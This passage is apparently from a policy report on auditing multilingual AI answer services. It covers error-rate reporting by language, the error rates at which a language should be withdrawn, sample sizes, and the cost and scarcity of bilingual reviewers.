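The EBU and BBC want AI developers to publish results regularly by language and market. For a public service, a useful report would give the number of answers reviewed, the rate of each type of error with its range, how closely reviewers agreed, and the date of the last change to the system. It should also name the service and its models. The institutes' joint tests published results by language but did not identify which model received which score, so a Telugu speaker could not use them to choose a safer model. A short spoken summary in each language would reach users who do not read the report.

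Before the audit, the operator should agree on which findings would make it withdraw the service in a language. Some errors call for immediate action even if the overall error rate is low. For example, if the service doubles a pesticide dose because of a mistranslated unit, the operator should stop giving doses in that language until it has fixed the fault.

For the overall rate, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1% serious errors. Six errors in 300 answers give an estimated rate of 2%, but the range around that estimate starts at 0.9%, so the auditor cannot yet be confident that the service is over the limit. A seventh error would move the whole range above 1%. An operator could reasonably keep offering the service in a language after six errors while reviewers quickly read a second sample.

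A new language should face a stricter test, in which the operator has to show that the rate of serious errors is below the limit. With 300 answers and a limit of 1%, the service passes only if it makes no serious errors. A service with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time, so the sample has to be larger or the limit higher. At a limit of 3%, the same service could make up to three serious errors and would pass about 93% of the time.

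A service that withdraws a language can stop writing new answers in it but keep those that a bilingual reviewer has approved, and pass other questions to a person. Operators may object that strict rules encourage them to drop small languages rather than improve service in them. A funder can weaken that incentive by paying for repairs and requiring the operator to restore the language by a set date.

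### Cost and scarce reviewers

Operators are likely to object first to the cost. At five minutes per answer, one reviewer needs 25 hours to read 300 answers, so a round with two reviewers each reading 300 answers in each of ten languages takes 500 hours. Four rounds a year would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job divided among at least 20 people. Comparing long passages could take twice as long, and the auditor would also have to pay for test questions, secure access and analysis. For a large service, this still costs far less than reading every answer. A service that cannot afford quarterly audits could have one before launch and another after each major change.

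The shortage of reviewers is a harder problem, since even the national institutes had only a few for most languages. Several services could share trained reviewers, particularly if the services answer questions about the same crops or benefits. Public broadcasters may be another source of reviewers, since the news study showed that their journalists can check AI answers in many languages, though the journalists would need training in pension rules or pesticide doses.

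For a language with very few reviewers, the operator should have a small sample of answers checked rather than assume that a good result in another language carries over, such as from Hindi to Bhojpuri. If reviewers find no serious errors in 60 answers, this shows only that the rate of serious errors is probably below about 5%, and the operator should publish that figure. If nobody is available to review even 60 answers, the operator can tell users that no one has checked the service in their language, and have a person handle questions about doses and deadlines.
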